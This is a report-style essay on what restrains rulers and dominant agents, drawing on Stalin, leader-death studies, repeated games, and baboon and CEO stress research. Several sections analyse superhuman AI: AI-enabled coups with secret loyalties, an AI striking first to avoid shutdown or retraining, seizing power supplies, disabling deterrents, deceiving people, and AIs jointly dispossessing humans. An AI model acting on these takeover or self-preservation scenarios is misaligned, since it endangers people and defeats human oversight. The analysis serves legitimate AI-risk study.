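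Death limits a ruler in advance as well, because it shortens the time over which power pays. Suppose rank is worth v a year to him and he expects to enjoy it for T years, so that

b = vT

Suppose v = 1 and the drawbacks of seizing power, pL + c + g, total 15. The attempt is then worthwhile for a man with 50 years left but not for one with 10. An agent that did not age could have a very large T, so even a mild desire for rank might outweigh the same drawbacks. Impatience would keep b finite. If the agent valued each year 5% less than the one before, endless rank would be worth about as much to it as 20 undiscounted years.

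The historical support for this second effect is weak. An old ruler has less time to enjoy what he gains, but he also has less to lose, since prison would take fewer years from him. He may also care about his children or his place in history, which outlast him. Ageing may weaken the drive itself, but Stalin remained dangerous in old age. Khrushchev recalled that after the war Stalin, then in his late sixties and seventies, was more capricious, irritable and suspicious than before.

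Because a ruler will eventually die, his colleagues also have a safer option than rebellion, which is to wait. Stalin's deputies endured him for years and then outlived him. The colleagues of a ruler who did not age would not have this option.

### What changes when a leader dies

Stalin's death changed Soviet government a good deal, but a single case cannot show how much one person matters. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) used leaders' deaths in office as a natural experiment. The timing of a fatal illness or accident usually has little to do with a country's economy, so if growth changes afterward, the change of leader is a likely cause.

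The study excluded 28 assassinations because political or economic trouble often leads to them, according to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, an account of the study for general readers. That left 77 deaths, 57 of which had enough economic data. The researchers compared growth in income per person over periods of three to seven years before and after each death.

Economic growth changed when leaders died, improving in some countries and worsening in others. The effect was strongest in autocracies with few constraints on the leader. If colleagues and institutions had been making the decisions, one death should have mattered little. Where they could not constrain the leader, his own aims and abilities had more influence on the country.

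The sample is fairly small, and economic growth is an indirect measure of how a person uses power, since a kind but incompetent ruler could damage growth as much as a cruel one. Even so, the study is stronger evidence than Stalin's case that as external restraints weaken, more depends on the particular person, including whatever internal restraints that person has.

### The soldiers and officials a secure ruler still needs

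Stalin could remove any of his subordinates, but he still needed subordinates to work out policies and carry them out. Rees stresses that supreme power did not make Stalin omniscient or ensure that people carried out his will. Kuibyshev and Molotov worked out most of the details of the Second Five-Year Plan. Security chiefs and ministers had considerable authority within their own domains, and Stalin had to keep pressing the bureaucracy to get results. To make industry easier to direct, the government split one industrial ministry into 22 between 1932 and 1941.

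This dependence did not let his subordinates overthrow him, but it meant that killing them could weaken him. Khrushchev blamed some of the Soviet defeats of 1941 on the purge of the army, which had begun with company and battalion commanders and extended to the highest military posts. A dictator who purges his officers has fewer competent ones when an enemy attacks. Subordinates can also work slowly, hide bad news or refuse an order to shoot, and a ruler facing mass refusal may lose power even if nobody has planned a coup.

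Even dictators now need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and some of these people may refuse to help someone seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense could do the necessary work, a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company would need far fewer willing humans.

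They name three risk factors. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves rather than to the law or an institution. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others would find hard to detect. A small group might have exclusive use of the most dangerous capabilities. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, where a would-be ruler normally needs the cooperation of many people.

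One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the online forum LessWrong pointed out that a person who seized power this way would have to trust the AI. He could not easily use humans to supervise it during the attempt, so an AI with its own aims might take power for itself. The ruler would depend on machines instead of on many people. Everyone else would have lost the ability to refuse, whether he or the AI ended up in power. A superhuman agent ruling on its own behalf would not have to trust a separate AI.

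### Who becomes a dictator

Dictators may have had weaker internal restraints than most people even before they took power. If so, we can't infer from their conduct that most people would behave the same way without external restraint.

The process in Svolik's model could produce this kind of selection. To reach an established position, a politician has to attempt one power grab after another, and anyone who hesitates at some stage stays where he is or loses to a rival. Suppose 5% of ambitious politicians have almost no scruples and are twice as likely as the others to go through with each of five grabs. They are then 32 times as likely to complete all five. If everyone who does so gains absolute power, this group will make up about 63% of absolute rulers. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a modest difference at each step could lead to a large one at the top.

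Stalin's early life offers some support. *Dictators and Autocrats* attributes his victory in the party partly to his single-minded devotion to politics. Before Stalin had absolute power, Lenin called him "excessively rude" and proposed replacing him as General Secretary with someone more tolerant and considerate, but the party kept him.

Others saw Stalin differently. According to History Today's *Stalin and the Communist Party in the 1920s*, he could be tactful in disagreement and mildly self-deprecating, and until the end of that decade many regarded him as a moderate who could bridge the party's left and right. He may have been hiding his intentions, or power may have made him worse. Khrushchev thought that traits only beginning to appear in Lenin's time grew into grave abuses later. Stalin's behavior alone cannot show which explanation is right, because colleagues may be unable to tell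 hidden ambition from ambition that has not yet developed.

Hereditary monarchs would be a somewhat fairer sample because they gain power by birth, although courtiers raise them to expect deference. Experiments that assign power at random avoid the selection problem more completely, but they can't give participants control of a country.

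## Repeated dealings between unequal players

A ruler's colleagues can restrain him by threatening to overthrow him, but most people rely on the milder threat of ending cooperation. That threat can keep a selfish person honest without police, violence or conscience if he expects to deal with the same people again. A grocer who sells bad fruit to a regular customer makes a little extra today but may lose years of business. He loses nothing by selling it to a tourist, who would not have come back anyway.

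People who could never defeat a superhuman agent could still refuse to work for it or trade with it, at least until it forced them. Whether their refusal would deter the agent depends on how much it would lose.

### When the future is worth more than cheating

Game theorists study this restraint with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If only one cheats, the cheat receives T, the temptation, and the other player gets the lowest payoff. If both cheat, each receives P, the punishment. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. In any single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat.

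Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It is low if the player is impatient or if the relationship may end soon. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats and then cheats forever. A player who always cooperates receives

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

A player who cheats now receives T once and P in every later round:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d)

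Cooperation pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and solving for d gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the condition is d ≥ 0.5, so both players can keep cooperating if they value the next round at least half as much as this one. At exactly 0.5, cooperating and cheating are each worth 6 in total.

Now suppose one player is stronger and receives 2.5 after a breakdown, perhaps because she has savings or can easily find another partner. She will cooperate only if d is at least 0.8. If she receives 4 after a breakdown, the formula gives 2, which d can never reach. She is then better off without the relationship, so she won't cooperate however patient she is. Her partner, who still gets only 1 after a breakdown, would cooperate if d is at least 0.5, but he can't sustain cooperation alone.

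The same numbers can be put into the inequality b > pL + c + g. The gain from cheating, b, is T − R, or 2. Retaliation is certain, so p = 1, and the loss L is d(R − P)/(1 − d). With d = 0.9, L is 18 for a player who falls back to 1, and 4.5 for one who falls back to 2.5. For a player who falls back to 4, L is −9, so retaliation leaves that player better off and patience is no restraint.

Real cooperation is more fragile than the formula implies. If both players know which round is the last, they will cheat in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If players retaliate permanently, a single mistake ends cooperation. And the formula shows only that cooperation can last once it exists. Two players who each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are.

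### Experiments with unequal partners

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) extends this reasoning to groups whose members differ in wealth and skill. Each round, every player receives an endowment of tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. Each contribution is multiplied by the contributor's productivity, r, and all players share the pool equally. With two players and r = 1.6, someone who contributes 10 tokens adds 16 to the pool and gets 8 back, so the pair gains 6 tokens but the contributor loses 2.

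Hauser and colleagues proved that everyone can keep contributing everything only if, for each player i with an endowment,

d ≥ eᵢ(n − rᵢ) / (sum of rⱼeⱼ for all the other players)

where n is the number of players and e is a player's endowment. This is the earlier condition, (T − R)/(T − P), applied to each player in turn. The top of the fraction reflects what a player saves by holding back, and the bottom reflects what the others can withhold in return.

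When one player has nearly everything, the others have almost nothing to withhold. If two players both have a productivity of 1.6, cooperation is impossible, however patient they are, once one of them holds more than 80% of the tokens. If the richer player's productivity is 1.9 and the poorer one's is 1.3, the limit rises to about 93%. Hauser and colleagues proved that there is always some share beyond which full cooperation fails.

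Some inequality can even help sustain cooperation. When players differ in productivity, the least productive one is the most tempted to hold back, because she gets the least in return for each token she contributes. Starting her with fewer tokens reduces what she can gain by cheating and leaves her partner with more to withhold in response. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, cooperation requires a d of at least 0.37 if the players start with equal tokens, but only 0.17 if the more productive player gets about 69% of them.

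The researchers tested the theory on 436 people recruited online. They assigned pairs at random to five versions of the game and told both partners each other's endowment and productivity. Each game lasted at least 20 rounds and then had a 50% chance of continuing after every round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The table gives the d that the formula requires for full cooperation and how often both partners gave everything.

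| Version | Player 1 | Player 2 | Required d | Both gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 tokens, r = 1.6 | 50 tokens, r = 1.6 | 0.25 | about 57% of rounds |
| Unequal endowments | 75 tokens, r = 1.6 | 25 tokens, r = 1.6 | 0.75 | about 29% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 tokens, r = 1.9 | 50 tokens, r = 1.3 | 0.37 | about 51% |
| More productive player richer | 75 tokens, r = 1.9 | 25 tokens, r = 1.3 | 0.23 | about 58% |
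| More productive player poorer | 25 tokens, r = 1.9 | 75 tokens, r = 1.3 | over 1 | about 16% |

Full cooperation was common in the three versions where the required d was below 0.5 and much rarer in the other two. Pairs earned the most when the more productive player was also richer. These pairs gave everything about as often as equal pairs did, so most of their advantage came from the more productive player having more of the tokens.

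The experiment also offers evidence about unequal power to punish, because players could punish each other only by withholding tokens. When only the endowments were unequal, the richer player could deprive the poorer one of 60 tokens a round but could lose only 20 in return. Richer players contributed a significantly smaller share of their tokens than their partners did.

When the more productive player was poorer, many richer players gave as many tokens as their partner but a smaller share of what they had. In 12.4% of rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 tokens and the richer one gave 25 out of 75. Under the formula, the richer player would not give everything, however patient they were, but a d of only 0.37 is enough to sustain this unequal exchange. The poorer player had enough power to get something, but far less than an equal would have got.

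These results come from games with small stakes, with an average bonus of $1.70. Some richer players may simply have thought that matching tokens was fair. Hilbe told Nautilus, a science magazine, that solving a simple model of a problem such as climate change does not solve the problem itself. The game also leaves out force. The richer player could refuse to share but could not take the poorer player's tokens, whereas a superhuman agent could take what weaker parties have.

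### Legal rights and trade for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using repeated trade to keep peace between humans and AIs. Under the proposal, capable AIs could make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and often want things that their customers do not.

The proposal is meant for AIs of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours. Under current law such an AI is its owner's property, and an owner who discovers the conflict will shut it down or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and so do the humans who foresee this. Salib and Goldstein assign each side a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a successful attack ends the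 game, so the victim cannot retaliate in a later round.

A peace treaty would not help, since no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. That right would benefit AIs at humans' expense, so an AI would expect humans to withdraw it as soon as they safely could.

Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce, and both sides gain from them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. In the model, each side gains 3 from each exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than it could have by attacking.

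That calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. If each exchange instead counts d times as much as the one before, with d slightly below 1, the series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Suppose the AI discounts the future by 5% a year. One exchange a week would then be worth about 3,000, and attacking would be worth more. One exchange a day would be worth about 21,000. The payoffs are invented, but they show that trade must be frequent or very profitable to outweigh a large immediate gain. An AI that disliked risk might accept a smaller gain from trade, because an attack could fail.

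Each side will attack if it expects the other to, even when trade is worth more than fighting. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights while they are still weak would be a believable sign that humans intend to cooperate, because humans would be giving something up.

They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. One review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But in most such cases each side could hurt the other, so we can learn little from them about trade with a partner who has nothing to fear.

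Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told the *Guardian* that demanding rights for AIs "would be a huge mistake". He thinks such rights would prevent people from shutting down dangerous systems. Salib and Goldstein disagree in their blog post *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights*, because they expect that people would override the rights after a frightening incident. They would also deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves, and would fine AIs that secretly gained power. An AI that owned property could lose some of it to a fine, but only while humans were still able to collect.

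### Why trade with people one can rob?

An agent able to take what it wants may have no reason to pay for it. Salib and Goldstein's main answer is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could complete her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in legal fees. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

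In a similar thought experiment, an AI wants only to discover prime numbers, and its progress depends on how many computer chips it has. If it uses some of those chips to control repair robots, it finds fewer primes. It might therefore pay humans to maintain its servers, even if the robots would do the job better. The more valuable its time on the chips becomes, the more it gains from hiring people.

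This works only if humans do not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also shows only that hiring people can be better than doing everything oneself, not that paying them is better than forcing them. The lawyer pays the accountant partly because the law forbids her to make him work for nothing. Salib and Goldstein warn that if humans could freely destroy AIs, their offers to AIs would look more like threats than bargains. The same would be true of offers to humans from an agent that could freely destroy them.

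Their article also gives a historical example of people whose usefulness did not protect them. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practicing Judaism, and used the money to find more victims. This damaged Portugal's trade, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there. But the inquisitors profited from each seizure, while the whole country bore the loss.

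Salib and Goldstein's best reply is that taking resources by force usually destroys some of them. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. If the AI were certain to win, it could expect 80% from fighting, and humans could keep up to 20% in a peaceful settlement. The most they could keep would then depend entirely on how much a war would destroy. If it would destroy only 1%, the AI would have no reason to leave them more than 1%.

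For this reason, Salib and Goldstein suggest preparing systems that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. This might deter an AI only somewhat stronger than humans, but a superhuman agent could find and disable such a system before attacking. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it would lose almost nothing by attacking and didn't need human labor. They reply that few AIs would be that powerful, and that rights could still prevent a war with the rest. That is a good argument for considering their proposal, but it doesn't cover the superhuman agent this report is about.

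A wish for status might give such an agent a reason to keep people alive that the prime-hunting AI would not have, since only living people can admire it. But it could win their admiration by deceiving them about itself, or settle for obedience and flattery, as some dictators seem to have done.

### Several agents of similar strength

A superhuman agent might also have equals. If several companies or governments built such agents at about the same time, each could be stronger than all humans together without being stronger than the others. Retaliation would then work among the agents much as it does among people. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, two of them could keep a bargain whenever d was at least 0.5, and agents that did not age might easily be that patient. If there were three or more agents, the others could also form a leveling coalition against any one that tried to dominate them.

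None of this requires the agents to treat humans well. Suppose two agents agree to seize everything humans own and split it equally, which adds 1 to each agent's payoff in every round, whether or not they keep cooperating with each other. T, R and P rise to 6, 4 and 2, and the required d is still (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 0.5, so their peace with each other is as secure as before. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in much this way between 1772 and 1795. Each was strong enough that the others insisted on a share, but Poland was too weak to stop them.

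Rivalry between strong powers sometimes protects a weak one. In 1839 the major European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, partly because none of them wanted another to control it, and the arrangement lasted until Germany invaded in 1914. Humans might be similarly safe if each superhuman agent feared that the others would gain too much by conquering humanity. They would be safer still if one of the agents cared about them and treated an attack on them as an attack on itself. Evenly matched agents might also value human help, since a small addition to one side could decide a conflict, but that would give the other side a reason to disarm humans first.

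The agents might also not be rivals. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one AI, if they shared the same goals and could coordinate, would in effect be a single decision-maker. They also think the first human-level AI might discourage investment in others. A world with many superhuman machines could therefore contain only one superhuman agent, with no equal to restrain it.

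## What high rank costs the body, in baboons and chief executives

Someone who has nothing to fear from other people still needs food, sleep and health. If high rank reduces these, the body might limit status-seeking even where no coalition, colleague or trading partner can. This bodily cost is c in the inequality b > pL + c + g, and so far its values have all been invented. Some of the best measurements of it come from wild baboons.

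Researchers have followed individual baboons in the Amboseli basin of southern Kenya almost every day since 1971. Each month they rank the adult males in each group by which ones submit to which. Males fight their way up, usually reach their highest rank between the ages of 7 and 12, and then fall in rank. High rank is the best single predictor of how many offspring a male fathers. Because males win rank by force, they are a better guide to dominance among humans than to prestige.

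### Hormones and epigenetic clocks

When the body is under strain, the adrenal glands release glucocorticoids, hormones that free stored energy for immediate use. The main one in humans is cortisol. Running for a bus or having a tense meeting with the boss can raise it. A short rise helps the body cope, but levels that stay high for long can weaken the immune system. Baboons excrete traces of these hormones, so researchers can measure them in droppings without catching the animals.

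Many things raise glucocorticoids, so a high level alone does not show the cause. Measuring T3, a thyroid hormone that helps set how fast the body burns energy, helps identify it. T3 falls when an animal uses more energy than it eats, but social stress hardly affects it. High glucocorticoids with low T3 therefore suggest an energy shortage. If T3 is normal, social stress such as fear of attack is more likely.

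An epigenetic clock estimates age from chemical marks on DNA, which change fairly regularly as an animal gets older. Researchers fit a statistical model to blood samples from animals of known age, then use it to see whether a particular animal looks older or younger than it is. *The temporary cost of dominance* (Ryan and Kuzawa, 2021) notes that people who look older than their real age by this measure tend to have shorter lives.

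### The alpha and the male just below him

Many researchers expected high rank to be stressful only while a hierarchy was unstable. The biologist Robert Sapolsky had found that high-ranking male olive baboons had lower glucocorticoid levels than other males in stable periods, but not in an unstable one.

*Life at the Top* (Gesquiere, 2011) tested this idea with 4,543 hormone samples from 125 adult males in five Amboseli groups over nine years. Lower-ranking males generally had higher glucocorticoid levels, but alphas had higher levels than males ranked second to eighth, and about the same levels as males ranked ninth to fourteenth.

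The gap in glucocorticoid levels between the alpha and the second-ranked male is the most informative, because both are strong and father many offspring. Males who held both ranks at different times had higher levels in their months as alpha, so the gap does not come only from differences between individuals. An unstable hierarchy raised levels among the males in general, but the difference between alphas and other males was just as large in months when the top three males kept their places.

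Gesquiere then looked for what alphas do more than second-ranked males do. Lower-ranking males challenged both about equally often, and females groomed both about equally. But alphas had 17% more conflicts and spent 29% more time guarding fertile females. Their extra strain therefore seemed to come mostly from using more energy, though it was unclear how much came from fighting and how much from guarding.

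Gesquiere, Adjangba and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic costs of social dominance in wild male baboons*, added T3 to the analysis, using records of 204 males over 14 years. Alphas had lower T3 and higher glucocorticoids than the other males, which points to a lasting shortage of energy. Their glucocorticoids were only 6% higher, according to Duke Today's *Being a Ladies’ Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons*.

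Both hormones varied with how long an alpha spent guarding fertile females, but not with how often he threatened or bullied other males. When guarding, he follows a female for days to keep other males away, and if she walks off while he is digging up food, he has to leave it. Susan Alberts, who led the research, suggested that aggression had no effect because the clashes may be too brief to matter, or because an established alpha can scare off a rival by raising an eyebrow or showing his teeth. Guarding explains only part of the physical strain, and the rest is still unexplained.

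Low-ranking males had higher T3 than high-ranking males below the alpha, but similar glucocorticoids. The low-ranking males seem to have less trouble with energy and more with social stress. A male who gave up the top rank would therefore exchange one kind of strain for another, and only the difference between the two should count as the harm of being alpha.

### Looking older at the top

Anderson, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons*, built an epigenetic clock from 277 blood samples. On average, the clock estimated alphas to be 10.95 months older than they were, a gap equal to 11.5% of a male's expected adult lifespan in Amboseli. The clock's typical error for a male was about ten months, so it is a poor guide to any one alpha's aging, but it can still detect an average difference between ranks.

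The researchers sampled 14 males twice, and 13 of them changed rank between samples. These males had higher estimated ages relative to their actual ages when they ranked higher. One rose from eighteenth place to alpha in 0.79 years, while his estimated age rose by 2.6 years. Two others had lower estimated ages in their second sample than in their first, and both were among those who had fallen furthest in rank.

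High-ranking females did not look older than their age. A female usually takes the rank just below her mother's without having to fight for it, which suggests that competing for rank matters more than having it. Anderson, Johnston and colleagues suspect that a male's rank is mainly a sign of how hard he competes. Building and keeping enough muscle to win may age him, regardless of what happens after he wins. Other research in Amboseli supports this, because changes in gene activity that go with high rank tend to appear before a male reaches it.

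It is less clear that high rank shortens these males' lives. Duke Today states that top-ranking males die younger, but the clock study describes only a trend toward higher mortality. Hardship in early life and weak social bonds both shorten the lives of Amboseli females, yet neither makes them look older on the clock. Ryan and Kuzawa point out that the effect of rank seems temporary and reversible. Because the clock uses blood, it may partly reflect changes in immune cells that come and go with rank.

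### Chimpanzees and macaques

Results from other primates are mixed. *Testing the Challenge Hypothesis in Stumptail Macaque Males* summarizes earlier findings on glucocorticoid levels during intense mating competition. Levels rose only in subordinate males in some species, only in the alpha in others, and not at all in still others.

For *The costs of dominance* (2010), Muehlenbein and Watts collected 67 fecal samples from 22 male chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda. High-ranking males did not have higher cortisol, but they had more testosterone, which can also suppress the immune system, and carried more kinds of parasitic worms. With about three samples per male, all from one summer, the study could easily have missed a difference in cortisol as small as the one in Amboseli.

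Wittig, Crockford and colleagues (2015), in *Single Aggressive Interactions Increase Urinary Glucocorticoid Levels in Wild Male Chimpanzees*, tested urine from nine males in Uganda's Budongo Forest and found higher glucocorticoid levels after a single aggressive encounter than after rest. This may not contradict the Amboseli results, because droppings reflect hormone levels over a longer period than urine does. A fight could cause a sharp, brief rise that shows up in urine but is averaged out in droppings.

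Wild male long-tailed macaques in Sumatra, however, apparently saved about as much energy as they lost while guarding females. Girard-Buttoz, Heistermann and colleagues (2014), in *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status of wild male long-tailed macaques*, found that guarding males ate less, and less fruit in particular, but also climbed less. Guarding did not lower their C-peptide, a by-product of making insulin that falls when an animal is short of energy.

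Among rhesus macaques, by contrast, high-ranking males lose condition over the mating season. Rhesus macaques breed at a fixed time of year, while long-tailed macaques can breed at any time. Girard-Buttoz and colleagues suggest that males without a short, intense season are better at keeping their energy in balance. If so, how much high rank harms a male's body depends partly on whether competition leaves him enough time to eat.

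### Human leaders with less cortisol

Human hierarchies are harder to compare, because people belong to several at once. A junior clerk may be a respected church leader. MindBlog's *Physiological benefits of leadership* (2012) quotes Sapolsky's point that people usually care most about the hierarchy in which they rank highest. He also argued that resting cortisol in other primates depends less on rank than on what rank means in a given species and group.

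He was commenting on research by Gary Sherman and colleagues, who found that military officers and government officials in leadership positions had less cortisol and less anxiety than people who were not leaders. In a second study, more powerful leaders had less of both than less powerful ones. Psychology in Action's *Bossing stress away* explains that the researchers measured power by a leader's authority and number of subordinates. Leaders with more power felt more in control, and this feeling statistically accounted for their lower stress.

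The research does not show that leadership makes people calm, because calm people may be more likely to win or accept promotion. HealthDay (2012) reported that the researchers hoped to follow people as they moved up and down the career ladder, which would be a better test.

Similar results come from the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, who hunt, fish and grow crops in villages where leaders can persuade people but not give them orders. For *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers* (2014), von Rueden, Trumble and colleagues showed villagers photographs of local men and asked who had the most influence in community debates. Adjusted for age, body size and income, cortisol was about half a standard deviation lower in the most influential quarter of men than in the least influential quarter. Influential men were also somewhat less likely to have a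 respiratory infection.

The more influential men quarreled more with other men, but they also had more partners who shared food and work with them. These partners accounted for about a third of the link between influence and lower cortisol. After one crop failure, only men in the top quarter for influence reported receiving help from outside their families. Men who earned more, by contrast, had higher cortisol.

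Prestige may harm the body much less than dominance does, and may even improve health, because an influential Tsimane man has friends who help him, whereas an alpha baboon has to guard what he has won. In the inequality, c would then be close to zero or negative for people who seek prestige, and physical harm would do little to restrain them. Von Rueden and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as that men with less influence might do more tiring work.

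### Executives under pressure

Chief executives have a great deal of control over their companies, but some have much safer jobs than others. Between 1985 and 1997, 33 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes and may then replace them. *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death*, a working paper by Borgschulte, Guenzel and colleagues (2021), uses these laws to study 1,605 executives of large American companies and estimates that those protected by the laws lived about two years longer.

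NBER's *Workplace Worries Take a Toll on Chief Executive Officers* (2021), a summary of the working paper, reports that each additional year under such a law lowered a typical executive's annual risk of death by about 5%. Most of the benefit came from the first few years of protection. The researchers chose chief executives partly because they are rich, so financial hardship is unlikely to explain the difference.

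Borgschulte and colleagues also studied industry downturns, in which the median company's share price fell by 30% and stayed down for at least two years. About 40% of the executives went through at least one. The 2021 version of the paper estimated that a downturn shortened an executive's life by 1.5 years, and the 2023 version reduced this to 1.1 years. The estimated gain from takeover protection stayed at about two years.

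Borgschulte and colleagues also used software to estimate how old executives looked in about 3,000 photographs from before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Executives whose industries suffered badly looked about a year older over the next decade than they otherwise would have. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025 again uses photographs, comparing changes in executives' faces rather than one executive's face with another's.

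The study has no direct measure of stress, as the researchers acknowledge in a passage that Medical Brief quotes. Executives under pressure may also sleep less, drink more or skip medical appointments. Any of these could shorten their lives, and each would still be a result of the job.

This research conflicts less with Sherman's than it appears to, because Sherman and colleagues compared leaders with other people, while Borgschulte and colleagues compared chief executives with one another. An executive in danger of losing his company could die younger than a protected one and still outlive most of his employees. Many of Sherman's leaders were also not at the very top. Gesquiere warned that combining several high ranks into one group may hide burdens that only the top individual bears, and a middle-ranking official with plenty of authority may be more like a second-ranked baboon than an alpha.

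### Defending rank and using it

The evidence from executives suggests that the harm comes from having to defend a high position. Executives protected from takeovers were still in charge but were harder to remove, and they lived longer. If holding rank were itself harmful, their extra years in office should have harmed their health.

Other studies also link higher stress hormones to social instability or lost status. Cheney, Crockford and colleagues found that male chacma baboons had higher glucocorticoids in periods of social instability. In *Rapid changes in plasma corticosterone and medial amygdala transcriptome profiles during social status change*, a study of male mice in groups of four, rank had no relation to stress hormones while the groups were stable. After the researchers reshuffled the groups, the previously dominant mice had the largest increase in stress hormones. Among 19 Tsimane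 men who had lost influence over four years, those who had lost the most had the highest cortisol.

But the Amboseli alphas do not fit this explanation well. They had higher glucocorticoid levels even when their rank was stable, although they were challenged no more often than second-ranked males were. Much of the physical strain came from using their rank to keep other males away from females. An alpha who stopped guarding females would presumably eat better, but he would lose most of the benefit of his rank. The evidence from industry downturns is also ambiguous, because downturns bring executives more work and harder decisions as well as a greater risk of dismissal.

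Defending high rank therefore explains some of its strain on the body, and the work that comes with the position explains more. But much of that work is necessary only because there are rivals. A male baboon has to guard a female because another male would otherwise mate with her. If no rival could approach her, he could eat without interruption. A ruler whom nobody could challenge might likewise avoid much of the strain of high rank, though Stalin still felt threatened long after he had defeated his opponents.

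### Whether the cost limits anyone

The physical toll of high rank can restrain a competitor by discouraging him or by making him unable to continue. There is little evidence of discouragement in baboons, since the research includes no reports of males who could have become alpha and declined. A male can die younger and still leave more offspring than one who never reached the top, so natural selection can favor seeking high rank even when it shortens life.

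There is better evidence that the body limits what a male can do with his rank. Amboseli alphas usually keep their position for a fairly short time and often father fewer offspring than a simple rank-based model predicts, while second-ranked males father slightly more than predicted. Gesquiere suggests that the strain on the alphas' health may explain this. Younger, stronger rivals could also explain the short tenures, and ageing makes males less competitive in other ways, including by lowering testosterone.

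The macaques show why this limit is hard to detect. Alpha male long-tailed macaques do not guard every fertile female, even when only one is fertile at a time. Guarding did not leave them short of energy, which may mean that energy is not what limits them, or that they stopped guarding before they ran short. If a limit works well, researchers may find healthy animals and conclude that the activity puts no strain on them. Researchers could test this by giving some males extra food and seeing whether they guard for longer.

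The evidence on chief executives is no clearer. Marginal Revolution's *CEO stress, aging, and death* (2020) quotes an early abstract of the study, which states that executives stayed in the job longer when laws made it harder for a buyer to replace them. Pressure might therefore make executives leave sooner, but the protected executives may also have stayed longer because nobody forced them out. The abstract also states that there was no evidence they accepted lower pay for this protection, though one might expect some of them to do so if they knew what pressure did to their health.

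They may not know, or may not care enough. In the inequality, c includes only costs that affect the decision. Losing a year or two of life at 80 is a real loss, but it may do little to restrain a 50-year-old deciding whether to run a large company. Tiredness is more likely to restrain him because he feels it the same day.

The body probably limits how much people and animals compete, and for how long, more than it limits whether they try to reach the top.

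### What an agent without fatigue would still spend

The body is an effective limit partly because each additional hour of effort costs more than the one before. Missing one meal does a baboon little harm, but missing a week of meals can be dangerous. Suppose x hours of competing for status are worth 10x to a person and cost

c = x²

The fifth hour raises the strain on the body from 16 to 25, an increase of 9, which is less than the gain of 10. A sixth hour would raise it to 36, and that increase of 11 would exceed the gain. The person therefore stops after five hours, even though status is still worth as much to them as before.

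Now suppose an artificial agent can buy computing power at a constant price, so that x hours cost it 2x. It gains 8 from every hour, including the thousandth. The numbers are invented, but the difference in shape is realistic. A person has one body and must stop competing to eat and sleep, while an artificial agent could run more copies of itself without growing more tired.

A superhuman agent would need chips and electricity to run each copy of itself, and it would presumably need more of both to win the admiration of a billion people than to win over a village. A shortage might stop a weak agent, but a superhuman one could take what it needed from people.

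The agent might also guard against rivals, much as an alpha does. Humans could not defeat it, but they might build another machine that could, so it would have a reason to watch their laboratories. Watching them would use some of its resources but need not interrupt its other activities. If the agent wanted to find prime numbers as well as gain status, it would have to divide its chips between the two, so a strong enough interest in primes could limit its pursuit of status.

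## Fatherhood, ageing and the fall in male competition

The strain of competing limits how long people can continue, and age and family may also reduce how much they want to. Men in their twenties are far more likely to die in fights than older men, and in many bird species, males confront rivals in spring but stop once they have chicks to feed. If the desire for rank weakened by itself in this way, people would restrain themselves even when nobody could oppose them.

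### Dividing time between rivals and children

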